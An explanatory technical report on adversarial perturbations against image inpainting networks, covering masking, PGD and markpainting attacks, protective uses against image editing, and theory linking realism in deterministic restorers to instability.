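# Adversarial perturbations against image inpainting models

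## What is image inpainting, and what does it mean to attack it?

Image inpainting is the task of filling in a missing or masked part of an image using the rest of it. People use it to repair damage, such as a scratch on an old photograph, and to remove unwanted things, such as a passer-by or a watermark. Conservators have retouched paintings for centuries, and *Markpainting* (Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) dates the digital version to the 1990s. Early programs spread colour inwards from the edge of the gap or copied matching patches from elsewhere in the picture. This works on grass or brick, but it cannot produce a face or an object that the rest of the picture does not contain (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2018, *Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention*). Neural networks trained on large collections of photographs can produce them, and most research since about 2016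 has used such networks.

In 2013 two research teams independently found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Inpainting networks have a similar weakness. An attacker can change the visible pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice and make the filled-in part blurred or wrong, and can sometimes choose what appears there. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, written δ.

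### The hole and the known region

A scanned photograph of a street, 512 pixels on each side, has a white scratch across a brick wall. The person restoring it paints over the scratch with a brush tool. The painted area is the hole, which the model must fill, and everything outside it is the known region. The program records the hole as a mask, m, a map the same size as the photograph with 1 in the hole and 0 elsewhere.

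Write x for the photograph, with the red, green and blue values of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel. The model f receives x⊙(1−m), which is the photograph with the hole blanked out. It also receives m, because otherwise nothing would distinguish a blanked pixel from a black one. What the model produces in the hole from this unaltered input is the clean fill. The program then usually pastes the fill into the original:

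restored image = x⊙(1−m) + f(x⊙(1−m), m)⊙m

An attacker adds δ to the photograph before it reaches the model, whose output becomes

f((x+δ)⊙(1−m), m)

Blanking comes after the addition, so it erases anything the attacker added inside the hole. If the attacker raises a pixel on the scratch from 0.90 to 0.93, the model still receives 0, because 1−m is 0 there. For a brick pixel next to the scratch, 1−m is 1, so when the attacker raises it from 0.40 to 0.43, the model receives 0.43. The attacker can therefore influence the repair only through the wall, the pavement and the rest of the known region. Khachaturov and colleagues note that pixels in the hole also receive no gradient (the quantity an attacker uses to decide which way to move each pixel), so a method that follows the gradient leaves them unchanged.

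This is a serious handicap for anyone who must choose δ without knowing the mask. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffusionGuard* that a perturbation spread over a whole picture can fail against an inpainter because only the part in the known region survives, and the person editing can make that region very small.

Papers differ over which value marks the hole. *EdgeConnect* (Nazeri, Ng and colleagues, 2019) uses 1, as this report does, while Choi and colleagues use 1 for the part to keep. Khachaturov and colleagues describe the hole as 0, although their formula only works if the hole is 1. Yu and colleagues fill the hole with white instead of black, which erases the perturbation just as completely.

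### Kinds of inpainting model

A hole in an image rarely has only one correct fill. A scratch across a photo of a brick wall may have covered a drainpipe or just more brick. *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (Suvorov, Logacheva et al., 2021) explains that a network trained to match the original pixels exactly learns to average the plausible fills, which produces a blur. The common remedy is an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real image content from generated content, and the inpainter is trained to produce fills that the discriminator classifies as real.

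Convolutional networks trained in this way dominated the field from about 2016 to 2021. Each layer computes its values from small neighbourhoods of the layer below, so information from distant parts of the picture must pass through many layers. Yu and colleagues calculate that a pixel needs at least six layers of widely spaced 3×3 filters before content 64 pixels away can affect it. Their own model makes a rough fill, then compares each patch of it with patches from the known region and rebuilds it as a weighted mixture of the closest matches, which they call contextual attention. EdgeConnect, the model of Nazeri and colleagues, draws the missing outlines and then colours them in. LaMa, from Suvorov and colleagues, uses Fourier transforms to give even its early layers access to the entire image. All three are feed-forward inpainters, meaning that they produce the fill in one pass and always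 give the same fill for the same input. LaMa has only 27 million parameters and is still in use. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) chose it for a method that typically needs a thousand fills to explain one decision of an image classifier. They grant that newer transformer and diffusion models produce better-looking fills, but with much more computation.

Transformers connect distant parts of an image directly. The main example for inpainting is *MAT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which is designed for large holes. It converts a 512 by 512 pixel image into 4,096 tokens, each a list of numbers representing a block of eight by eight pixels, and updates every token with a weighted average of others. Tokens in the hole contain no information at the start, so the model subtracts 100 from the scores it uses to compute their weights, which brings those weights close to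 zero. The model processes the image in small windows. If a window contains a usable token, all its tokens count as usable in the next round, so the filled area grows inwards from the known region. MAT runs in one pass like the convolutional models, but it also takes random noise as an input and can return several different fills for one photograph.

Latent diffusion inpainters work in a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design in which an encoder shrinks the image, a network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In the best-known open version, described in sd-legacy's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*, the encoder reduces each side by a factor of eight, so the street photograph becomes a 64 by 64 grid.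 The noise-removing network has five extra input channels, four for the encoded photograph with its hole and one for the mask. A text prompt such as "red brick wall" guides every step. A perturbation has to pass through the encoder before it can disturb anything else. Because the process starts from random noise, the fill changes from run to run. When Rombach and colleagues showed people pairs of fills, they chose the latent diffusion model's fill over LaMa's 68% of the time.

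### What the attacker may change, wants and knows

An attack on the street photograph is of little interest if everyone can see it, so researchers set a budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers state budgets in those steps. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1, and 16/255, which Choi and colleagues use in their main tests, is about 0.063. The brick pixel at 0.40 is stored as 102, so a budget of 8/255 allows it to end up anywhere from 94 to 110. Khachaturov and colleagues state their budgets on the 0 to 1 scale and describe 0.05, a little under 13/255, as usually invisible. They also test 0.3, about 77/255, and accept that those changes are visible. Some software keeps pixel values between −1 and 1, where the same ε is half as large a change relative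 to the full range.

The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. If the scratch covers 5% of the photograph, the attacker can slightly adjust about 750,000 values in the known region.

Attacks also differ in their goal. Let D be some measure of the difference between two images. An untargeted attack pushes the output as far as possible from the clean fill:

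maximise D( f((x+δ)⊙(1−m), m), f(x⊙(1−m), m) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attack pulls the output towards an image t that the attacker has chosen:

minimise D( f((x+δ)⊙(1−m), m), t ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Khachaturov and colleagues give an example of the latter. They perturbed a black-and-white cartoon so that six different inpainters, asked to fill a blank rectangle in it, each produced something resembling the *Mona Lisa*. They also perturbed a watermarked picture with the picture itself as the target, and an inpainter that had cleanly removed the watermark from the unperturbed picture painted it back in. The usual way to find δ for either goal is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient and clips the result to the budget after each one.

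Computing that gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them works in a white-box setting, and the weights of openly published models such as LaMa and Stable Diffusion can be downloaded. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks the weights and typically computes δ on a different model, hoping that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, adds a gray-box category for cases where the two models share a known part, such as a public encoder. The distinction matters when reading results because a perturbation that ruins the output of the model it was computed on may do much less to a commercial editor whose workings are secret.

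Several other techniques have similar names. The adversarial loss described above is used to train an inpainter and does not involve tampering with its input. Data poisoning alters images that a model will later learn from, whereas the attacks discussed here target a trained model without changing its weights. Attacks on detectors of inpainted images aim to stop a classifier from flagging a retouched photograph, not to change the quality of the fill.

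### Measuring the difference

Researchers mostly report four measures. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on pixel error. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. A typical error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.01 gives 40, so a higher PSNR means a closer match. SSIM, structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and reaches 1 for identical images. Nazeri and colleagues report both but warn that such measures can give good scores to fills that look wrong.

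LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to recognise image content and measures the distance between the resulting features; it is 0 for identical images and rises as they diverge. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares whole sets of images and so has no meaning for a single repaired photograph. Lindl and colleagues describe the calculation. A classifier called InceptionV3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and the researcher computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of those numbers for the real images, and μ_g and Σ_g for the generated ones. Then

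FID² or FID, depending on the author's notation, = ‖μ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ + Σ_g − 2(ΣΣ_g)^½)

and a lower value means that the two sets have more similar statistics.

A score also depends on what the researcher compares the fill with. When Khachaturov and colleagues ran EdgeConnect on 16 unperturbed photographs, its fills scored only 18.2 decibels against the original content of the hole, because a reasonable guess at missing brickwork still differs from the real bricks. A low score against the original is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Comparing the fill with the clean fill isolates the effect of δ, at least for a feed-forward inpainter. With a diffusion inpainter, two unperturbed runs give different fills, so the experimenter has to fix the starting noise or average over many runs. For targeted attacks, the distance to the target t also matters, because a fill can differ greatly from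 the clean one without resembling t.

### Who would do this, and why

An attacker might want to spoil somebody else's restoration, so that the repaired wall comes out smeared or contains something embarrassing. The attacker would need to alter the street photograph before the restorer loads it, for instance by supplying the scan. A researcher might run the same computation to find out how badly a model can fail under a given limit on the size of the perturbation, because ordinary test photographs do not reveal this.

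The last motive is protection, when image owners want to stop others from editing their images. Khachaturov and colleagues proposed this use in 2021. They show a photograph of the crowd at the United States Congress on 6 January 2021 from which an inpainter has removed a participant, with no obvious trace. They argue that if the publisher had first perturbed the photograph towards a plain red target, the same removal would have left a red patch. Choi and colleagues worry about a different forgery, in which somebody keeps a celebrity's face and has the model generate a new background showing an arrest. In that case the face is the known region and nearly everything else is the hole, so the protective perturbation has to be on the face.

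Most work since 2023 has this protective aim. Zhang and colleagues list 20 methods from 2023 to 2026 for protecting pictures from image editors and inpainters, starting with PhotoGuard. Their survey deliberately excludes research that treats perturbations as a threat, so it cannot show what share of the field is protective, but recent papers also aim to protect images. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) presents its perturbation as a privacy defence. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) proposes a single perturbation that owners could reuse on many pictures, and lists inpainting among the edits such methods try to disrupt. *SPIN* (October 2026) optimises a bounded perturbation against editing by written instruction, a related task in which the model may redraw the whole image.

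In this literature, the person who adds δ is the "defender" or "protector", and the person running the inpainter is the "malicious user" or "adversary". The defender succeeds when the edit fails, so Choi and colleagues count a lower PSNR as a better result, although it would be a worse one for someone restoring the street photograph. In the protective studies, most of the pictures are celebrity portraits, and the model usually redraws the surroundings to fit a prompt rather than repairing a scratch. A perturbation that wrecks such an edit shows that the model is vulnerable under those conditions, but doesn't show how much it would harm a narrow repair with plenty of intact wall on either side.

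## How is a perturbation that spoils the fill computed?

An attacker working on the street photograph can adjust about 750,000 colour values, but adjusting them at random achieves little. *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested 16 networks that colourise, deblur, denoise, enlarge or restyle pictures, though none that inpaint. Random noise of up to 8/255 added to the inputs changed the outputs about as much as it changed the inputs. Changes computed from the networks' gradients, within the same limit, degraded the outputs of all but the denoising networks far more than they degraded the inputs.

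To use gradients, the attacker first has to express "spoil the fill" as a number. Write y₀ for the model's output on the unperturbed photograph and y(δ) for its output on the perturbed one. With squared error inside the hole as the measure of difference, the untargeted problem becomes

maximise L(δ) = ‖m⊙(y(δ) − y₀)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

where ‖·‖² means squaring all the values and adding them up. Multiplying by m discards everything outside the hole, so L measures only how far the fill has moved. The targeted problem, with t for the chosen image, becomes

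minimise ‖m⊙(y(δ) − t)‖², within the same budget

*Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) poses the same two problems for networks that edit faces or restyle whole pictures, and compares several reference images on the face editor StarGAN. The untargeted attack, which pushes the output away from the clean output, displaced it by 1.57 on the paper's squared-error scale. Pulling the output towards a white image displaced it by 0.69, and towards a black image by 0.34. This comparison favours the untargeted attack, because that attack maximises displacement from the clean output. An attacker who wants a particular picture to appear would instead measure the remaining distance to t.

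### A missing pixel and its two neighbours

Suppose one grey pixel is missing at the edge of a wall. Its nearest neighbour has the value a, and the next pixel along has the value b. A simple inpainter continues the trend in a straight line and fills in 2a−b. If a is 110 and b is 100 (in steps of 1/255), the clean fill is 120.

With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise a to 118 and lower b to 92. This changes the fill from 120 to 2×118 − 92 = 144, a shift of 24/255, which is three times the change in either visible pixel. In general, raising a by ε adds 2ε to the fill and lowering b by ε adds another ε, for a total of 3ε.

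The fill is much harder to change when the inpainter averages the two neighbours. The inpainter fills in (a+b)/2, and the attacker's best choice within the budget is to raise both pixels by ε, which raises the fill by ε.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule for any output that is a weighted sum of its inputs. The largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 2+1 = 3 for 2a−b and ½+½ = 1 for the average. Both inpainters fill a hole in a uniformly grey wall perfectly, because their signed weights add up to 1. The negative weight on b lets the attacker shift 2a−b further than the average, but only by moving the two neighbours in opposite directions. Raising both by 8 moves 2a−b by only 8.

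### One step along the sign of the gradient

A real inpainter has no short formula that gives the weights, but an attacker who has the model can compute a local substitute for them. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, also gives the gradient g of the loss L with respect to every input value. Each gᵢ is the rate at which L rises as input value i rises. For small changes δᵢ to the input values, the change in L is roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all the values.

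The budget limits each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by saving on one pixel to spend on another. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises L:

δ = ε·sign(g)⊙(1−m)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for classifiers. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a brick pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts instead of adding, to lower the distance to t.

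In the untargeted problem, when δ is zero, the perturbed fill and the clean fill are identical, so L is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives the attacker no direction in which to move. The attacker can avoid this by first adding a little random noise, or by pushing the fill away from some other image, such as the original content of the hole. Ruiz and colleagues tried something close to the second method on StarGAN, pushing the edited face away from the unedited one. With repeated steps, this worked almost as well as pushing it away from the clean output (1.44 against 1.57).

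For the inpainter 2a−b, a single step in the right direction is exact, because the gradient stays the same however far the neighbours have moved. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a step of the full ε may overshoot. On a network that turns zebras into horses, Ruiz and colleagues visibly disrupted 21% of the outputs with one step and all of them with 20 smaller steps within the same budget. On GANimation, a face editor, the figures were 0% and 35%.

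### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats the sign step many times and recomputes the gradient each time. For an untargeted attack on a feed-forward inpainter, the attacker computes the clean fill once, sets δ to random values between −ε and ε in the known region, and repeats the following lines:

1. **Forward pass.** Run the inpainter on the current picture: y = f((x+δ)⊙(1−m), m).
2. **Loss in the hole.** Compute L = ‖m⊙(y − y₀)‖².
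3. **Gradient on the known region.** Backpropagate from L to the input to get g, which is zero inside the hole.
4. **Sign step.** Replace δ with δ + s·sign(g)⊙(1−m), where s is a step size well below ε.
5. **Clipping.** Set any value of δ above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε. Then adjust δ wherever x+δ has left the range from 0 to 1, since no image file can store such a colour.

The "projected" in the name refers to the clipping, which moves δ back to the nearest point the budget allows. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses both kinds of clipping in its attack on networks that enlarge pictures.

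In the toy case, let s be 2/255 and suppose that the random start has raised a by 3 and b by 5. The fill has gone from its clean value of 120 to 121, so the gradient points towards brightening it further, which means raising a and lowering b. After one step, a is up by 5, b is up by 3 and the fill is 127. After seven steps, both neighbours have reached the limit and the fill is 144. If the random start had darkened the fill, PGD would have lowered a and raised b, and the fill would have ended at 96, which is equally far from 120.

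Researchers choose different step sizes. In the super-resolution study, Choi and colleagues took 50 steps of ε/50, so a pixel reaches the limit of ε only if every step goes in the same direction. Ruiz and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.05. Their steps add up to four times the limit, which leaves room to reverse direction when the gradient changes sign. In one of their experiments, Khachaturov and colleagues took 500 steps of ε/100.

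PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point and may stop at a perturbation that isn't the most damaging one. To test how much this matters for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and the final values were very similar, even though the perturbations were far apart. They conjecture that other methods based only on gradients will not do much better. Inpainters may behave differently. The damage PGD finds is a lower bound on what an attacker can do, so a failed PGD attack does not prove that a model is safe.

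Attacks on diffusion inpainters still use the same loop, and *Anti-Inpainting* builds on it. The loss in line 2 usually has to change, because these models produce the fill over many denoising steps from a random start.

### Why the loss should cover only the hole

An attacker could leave out the m in line 2 and compare the two restored pictures as a whole. This seems harmless, but the program copies the known region straight into the result, along with whatever the attacker has added to it. The loss then becomes

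‖(1−m)⊙δ‖² + ‖m⊙(y(δ) − y₀)‖²

The new first term is the size of the perturbation, which the attacker can raise by changing pixels that have no effect on the fill.

On the street photograph this term would be large. The scratch contains about 39,000 colour values and the known region about 747,000. With a budget of 8/255, noise at the limit throughout the known region adds about 735 to the loss, although nobody can see it. That is almost twice the roughly 393 added by a typical error of 0.1 throughout the fill, which would be easy to see.

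It can also make PGD move pixels in the wrong direction. The gradient of the first term is 2δ, which pushes each pixel further in the direction it has already moved. The table shows the toy case from the same random start as before, which raises a by 3 and b by 5. All values are in steps of 1/255.

| Step | Hole only: change in a, b | Fill | Whole picture: change in a, b | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
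| Start | +3, +5 | 121 | +3, +5 | 121 |
| 1 | +5, +3 | 127 | +5, +7 | 123 |
| 2 | +7, +1 | 133 | +7, +8 | 126 |
| 3 | +8, −1 | 137 | +8, +8 | 128 |
| 7 | +8, −8 | 144 | +8, +8 | 128 |

With the whole-picture loss, b keeps rising because it started above its original value, although lowering it would change the fill more. At +8 the two influences on b cancel and PGD stops, having moved the fill by 8 instead of 24. Another random start might have avoided this trap, but the hole-only loss doesn't have one in this example.

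Computing the loss over the whole picture can weaken a targeted attack. Suppose that t matches the original photograph outside the hole. The attacker minimises the distance to t, so every change to a copied pixel counts as an error. If the target for the missing pixel is 144, the best compromise raises a by 8 but lowers b by only 4, and the fill reaches only 140. If t is plain red everywhere, minimising the loss also shifts the known pixels towards red, whether or not that reddens the fill.

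In one experiment in their super-resolution study, Choi and colleagues also separated the region the attacker changes from the region where the loss is measured. They perturbed only the central quarter of each small picture and measured damage only in the part of the enlarged picture outside that quarter. The damage was much smaller than when they perturbed the whole picture, but it did spread. For ESRGAN, the most vulnerable network, the outer region fell below 30 decibels in almost every setting, and they treated pictures above that level as visually identical. These figures are not estimates for inpainting, because the super-resolution networks received the true pixels of the region where damage was measured, and an inpainter does not.

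The loss can also be computed on the network's internal activations instead of its output. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues tried an attack that flattens these activations. It was generally weaker than the attack on the output, and it hardly affected a deblurring network that the output attack ruined. Ruiz and colleagues also found internal attacks weaker on StarGAN, where attacking one layer at a time changed the output by at most 0.82, compared with 1.37 for the loss on the output.

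### Markpainting

Khachaturov and colleagues call their method for targeted attacks on inpainters markpainting. They published one algorithm for a known mask and another that handles unknown masks by averaging over many random holes. The known-mask version differs from plain PGD in its loss and in its ability to attack several models at once.

The loss compares the output y with the target t in two ways:

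L_mark = P(y, t) + α·MSE(y, t), with α = 4

P is a perceptual loss that, like LPIPS, compares learned features, in this case from the VGG network. Khachaturov and colleagues include the squared error to penalise large departures from the target, and the perceptual loss to bring out detail that people can recognise. They chose the weight of 4 by experiment.

With x′ for the picture as it changes, s for the step size and 1 in the hole, the algorithm is:

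```
x′ ← x
repeat for the chosen number of iterations:
    v ← 0
    for each inpainter f in the collection:
        y ← f(x′⊙(1−m), m)
        v ← v + s·sign(gradient of L_mark(y, t) with respect to x′)
    x′ ← x′ − v⊙(1−m)
    clip x′ to within ε of x, and to the range 0 to 1
return x′
```

The attacker can start from the photograph itself, without adding random noise, because the clean fill normally differs from the target t, so the gradient is not zero. The minus sign moves the fill towards t. The published pseudocode omits the last line of the loop, which does the clipping, and Khachaturov and colleagues mention clipping only when they describe their experiments. Clipping is necessary because 500 steps of ε/100 could otherwise change a pixel by five times the budget.

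The paper's text and formulas use the mask values inconsistently, which using 1 for the hole throughout resolves. The published algorithm for unknown masks multiplies the step by m instead of 1−m, so it needs the opposite convention. The paper's statement of the optimisation problem also has the masked input where the target should be.

When there are several inpainters, the algorithm adds up their signed steps. If the steps from six models all lower a colour value, it falls by 6s, and if three lower it and three raise it, it stays the same. Taking the sign of each gradient before adding prevents a model with unusually large gradients from having more influence than the others. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass per model, so 500 iterations on six inpainters take 3,000 of each. The researchers made their *Mona Lisa* cartoon this way, using as the target the same cartoon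 with the portrait pasted into the blank rectangle.

How several goals are combined in one perturbation can affect the result. Ruiz and colleagues wanted a single perturbation that would disrupt GANimation, a face editor, whichever facial expression the user requested. Adding the losses for all the expressions before each sign step disrupted 54% of the outputs, while rotating through the expressions, one per step, disrupted 76%. They varied the instructions to one face editor and did not test multiple inpainters or markpainting's voting scheme.

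Khachaturov and colleagues put a watermark on Vincent van Gogh's *Boats at Sea* and attacked the inpainter CRFILL. They ran the algorithm with t = x and the watermark as the hole. The owner of a picture needs no separate target image, since the picture already contains the mark that the inpainter should produce. CRFILL received no trace of the mark, so only the perturbation in the surrounding image can have led it to generate the mark again.

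*A new way to detect ‘deepfake’ picture editing* (2021), the researchers' plain-language account on Light Blue Touchpaper, proposes that photo agencies treat their stock photographs this way, and describes the changes as "not themselves very visible". But the van Gogh demonstration used a budget of 0.3, at which the changes are visible. The demonstration shows that an inpainter can restore a mark hidden from it, but not that an agency could achieve this without visibly altering the photograph.

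An algorithm that needs the mask in advance suits watermarks, because the agency knows where its mark is and anyone removing it has to cover at least that area, although a thief's brush strokes will rarely match the agency's mask exactly. Somebody protecting a portrait usually doesn't know what area an editor will select, so Choi and colleagues compute their DiffusionGuard perturbations over masks of varied shapes.

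## Why can a small change to visible pixels ruin the missing part?

Most of the known region usually lies far from the hole. Khachaturov and colleagues tested whether these distant pixels affect the fill by masking out a squirrel's eye in a photograph. The fur beside the hole suggests more fur, and only the animal's outline and pose indicate that an eye belongs there. In the first round of their attack on EdgeConnect, the gradients were strong both around the eye and across the rest of the picture. They conclude that an attacker can spread a perturbation over the whole image instead of concentrating it beside the hole. This evidence comes from one photograph and one network. They also exaggerated the gradients to make them visible, so their gradient map shows which pixels affect the fill but not by how much.

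Spreading the changes helps the attacker because small effects add up. Suppose that a missing pixel is a weighted sum of 10,000 colour values from all over the photograph, 5,500 with a weight of 0.001 and 4,500 with a weight of −0.001. The weights add up to 1, as they do for the inpainter 2a−b. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the more damaging direction shifts the fill by 10,000 × 0.001 × 8/255, or 80/255. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only 0.8/255. (The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, which is 100 here.)

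If a model filled the hole with the average of all visible pixels, the fill would depend on every one of them, but changing each pixel by at most ε could not move the average by more than ε. Dependence on distant pixels therefore explains how an attacker can spread small changes across the image, but not why their total effect is so large. Part of the reason is that the visible pixels are consistent with more than one fill.

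### Many fills fit the same surroundings

The number of reasonable ways to fill a hole depends partly on its size. *Attack Deterministic Conditional Image Generative Models for Diverse and Controllable Generation* (Chu, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a masked face, which could be happy or angry, and notes that a hole of a few pixels has practically one reasonable fill. A thin scratch across brickwork can be filled in far fewer reasonable ways than a missing face.

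In an extreme case, a hole is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), whatever surrounds it, and the inpainter bases its fill on one visible pixel, whose brightness v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A network trained to minimise squared error fills the hole with the average, 0.5. This grey fill is stable because changing v doesn't affect it. But the real photographs in this example never have grey there, so a discriminator would reject every fill. A network that always fills the hole with black is just as stable, and each of its pictures is plausible, but it never produces a white fill.

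To match real photographs, an inpainter has to paint black half the time and white half the time. If it always gives the same fill for the same input, the choice can depend only on v. Painting white whenever v is above 0.5 gives the right totals, but white holes would then appear only beside bright pixels, while in the real photographs they are just as common beside dark ones. The inpainter can match the photographs more closely by dividing the range of v into narrow bands and alternating between black and white from one band to the next.

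If each band is 0.01 wide, the midpoints of two neighbouring bands differ by 0.01 in v and by 1 in the fill, so the slope between them is 100, compared with an amplification of 3 for 2a−b. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) can flip the fill from any starting brightness. Bands 0.001 wide would match the real combinations more closely, but the slope would be at least 1,000.

Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, illustrate the same conflict with a disk of radius 1. The restorer receives the horizontal position v of a random point on the disk and has to supply the vertical position. They compare two versions of the formula

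vertical position = √(1−v²)·sin(αv)

With α = 1, the answers form a gentle curve that covers little of the disk. With α = 50, they zigzag so densely that a sample of 1,000 looks like random points from the whole disk and gets almost perfect scores on standard statistical tests. Near the centre, moving v by 0.01 changes the answer by about 0.01 when α = 1 and by about 0.48 when α = 50. A small network trained with only an adversarial loss also learned to produce answers that zigzag. Penalising sensitivity during training made the curve smoother, but it then covered less of the disk.

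### A theorem about realistic restorers

Two requirements, realism and consistency, make a restorer more prone to this behaviour. A restorer is perfectly realistic if its restored images, taken as a whole, have the same statistics as real images. It is perfectly consistent if damaging a restored image in the same way gives back the input. Inpainting programs that paste the fill into the original photograph are automatically consistent, because masking the result again leaves exactly the original known region.

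In the 2022 paper, Ohayon and colleagues proved that a restorer can meet both requirements perfectly only if, for each input, it picks at random from the possible originals, each with its correct probability. In the proof, consistency fixes how likely each input is for a given image, and realism fixes how common each image is. By Bayes' rule, these together determine how likely each image is for a given input. A deterministic restorer, which always gives the same output for the same input, can meet both requirements only if the input determines the original.

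A deterministic restorer might still come close. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved that the closer it comes, the more unstable it must be. Write f(v) for the image that the restorer produces from the input v. Their theorem gives a minimum for its Lipschitz constant:

Lip(f) ≥ c₁/√W − c₂

W measures how far the restorer is from being perfectly realistic and consistent. It is the Wasserstein distance between two collections of pairs. The first pairs each original with its damaged input, and the second pairs each restored image with its input. The distance is roughly how far, on average, the members of one collection would have to move to turn it into the other. The minimum grows to infinity as W approaches zero, and cutting W to a quarter doubles the first term.

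The theorem's two main conditions are that the restorer is deterministic and that the damage loses information, so that some inputs (with a combined probability above zero) fit more than one original. For any upper limit on W, however large, there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ that hold for every deterministic restorer within that limit, whatever its architecture or training.

Leaving aside some constants for converting between measures of distance, the proof runs as follows.

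1. Because the damage loses information, some inputs fit two separate groups of originals. Both groups have a probability above some minimum, and every image in one group is at least a distance β from every image in the other.
2. Match each real pair (original and input) with one of the restorer's pairs (restored image and input), keeping the average distance as small as possible. That average is W. Few pairs can be much further from their match than the average, so all but a small share lie within a distance d = t√W, where t is a fixed number.
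3. If t is large enough, the remaining share is too small to eliminate either group. At least one input v therefore has an original x₁ from the first group and an original x₂ from the second, both with close matches.
4. Those matches are outputs of the restorer, f(v₁) and f(v₂). The inputs v₁ and v₂ are both within d of v, so they are at most 2d apart. The outputs are within d of x₁ and x₂, which are at least β apart, so the outputs are at least β − 2d apart.
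5. Dividing the output change by the input change gives a slope of at least (β − 2d)/2d, which equals β/2d − 1 and grows without limit as d shrinks.

In the black-or-white case, β is 1. If the inputs are at most 0.01 apart, the last step gives a slope of at least 99, close to the slope of 100 for bands 0.01 wide.

A restoration model can produce realistic results and still be stable. Ohayon and colleagues show this with a number that has noise added to it, where the original number and the noise both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Dividing the noisy number by √2 gives results with exactly the right distribution, and any change in the input changes the output by only about 0.7 times as much. But this method gives up consistency with the noise process, because each restored value comes from only one noisy value, while any original can produce many. An inpainter that pastes its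 fill into the photograph cannot give up consistency in this way to gain stability.

The theorem gives no values of c₁ and c₂ for photographs, so nobody can use it to calculate how unstable LaMa has to be. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the worst pair of inputs, so a network could have a huge constant and still be stable around most pictures.

### Tests on real networks

To see whether the instability is widespread, Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 super-resolution networks, which enlarge pictures fourfold rather than inpaint them. They changed each pixel of the small input by at most 1/255 and measured how much more the output changed than the input, averaged over 100 pictures. As a stand-in for W, they used a version of FID that compares pairs of images. The networks that scored best on realism and consistency amplified the perturbation most. The main plots omit networks far from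 this trend. Those networks don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum for the instability.

Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge that all the highly realistic networks in this test had been trained with an adversarial loss. The test therefore can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of that training method. Choi and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarially trained networks amplify perturbations because they produce sharp textures. Ohayon and colleagues agree that this contributes but argue that the underlying problem is the lack of randomness.

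They also attacked GFPGAN, a realistic face restorer, on 1,000 noisy portraits of 32 by 32 pixels. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they altered the portraits to make a classifier more likely to label the enlarged faces female. The inputs looked almost unchanged, but details such as make-up and jewellery appeared in the outputs. A second classifier, not used in the attack, labelled 63.3% of the faces female before the attack and 72.2% after. For a blurrier network, trained only to match the original pixels, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

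The test most like the street photograph repair is in the 2022 paper, where Ohayon and colleagues trained inpainters on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some networks were deterministic, and others also received random noise. For each type, they trained one version with only an adversarial loss and another with an added penalty for sensitivity to perturbations. The penalty made the deterministic network's faces visibly worse, but it hardly affected the quality of the random network's faces and increased their variety. Both types used an adversarial loss, so this difference supports the view that randomness matters.

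### Does random sampling avoid the problem?

In the black-or-white case, an inpainter could ignore v and toss a coin. Its pictures would have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and changing the visible pixel would not alter the odds. The theorem doesn't cover such an inpainter, because its fill also depends on the coin toss. Even if experimenters fixed the random numbers, as they do to compare runs, the fill would be the same for every value of v.

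However, a network that accepts random noise may make little use of it. The random inpainter that Ohayon and colleagues trained without the sensitivity penalty returned almost the same face each time and behaved much like a deterministic inpainter. MAT also takes random noise as an input, but Chu and colleagues found the variety in its fills hard to perceive.

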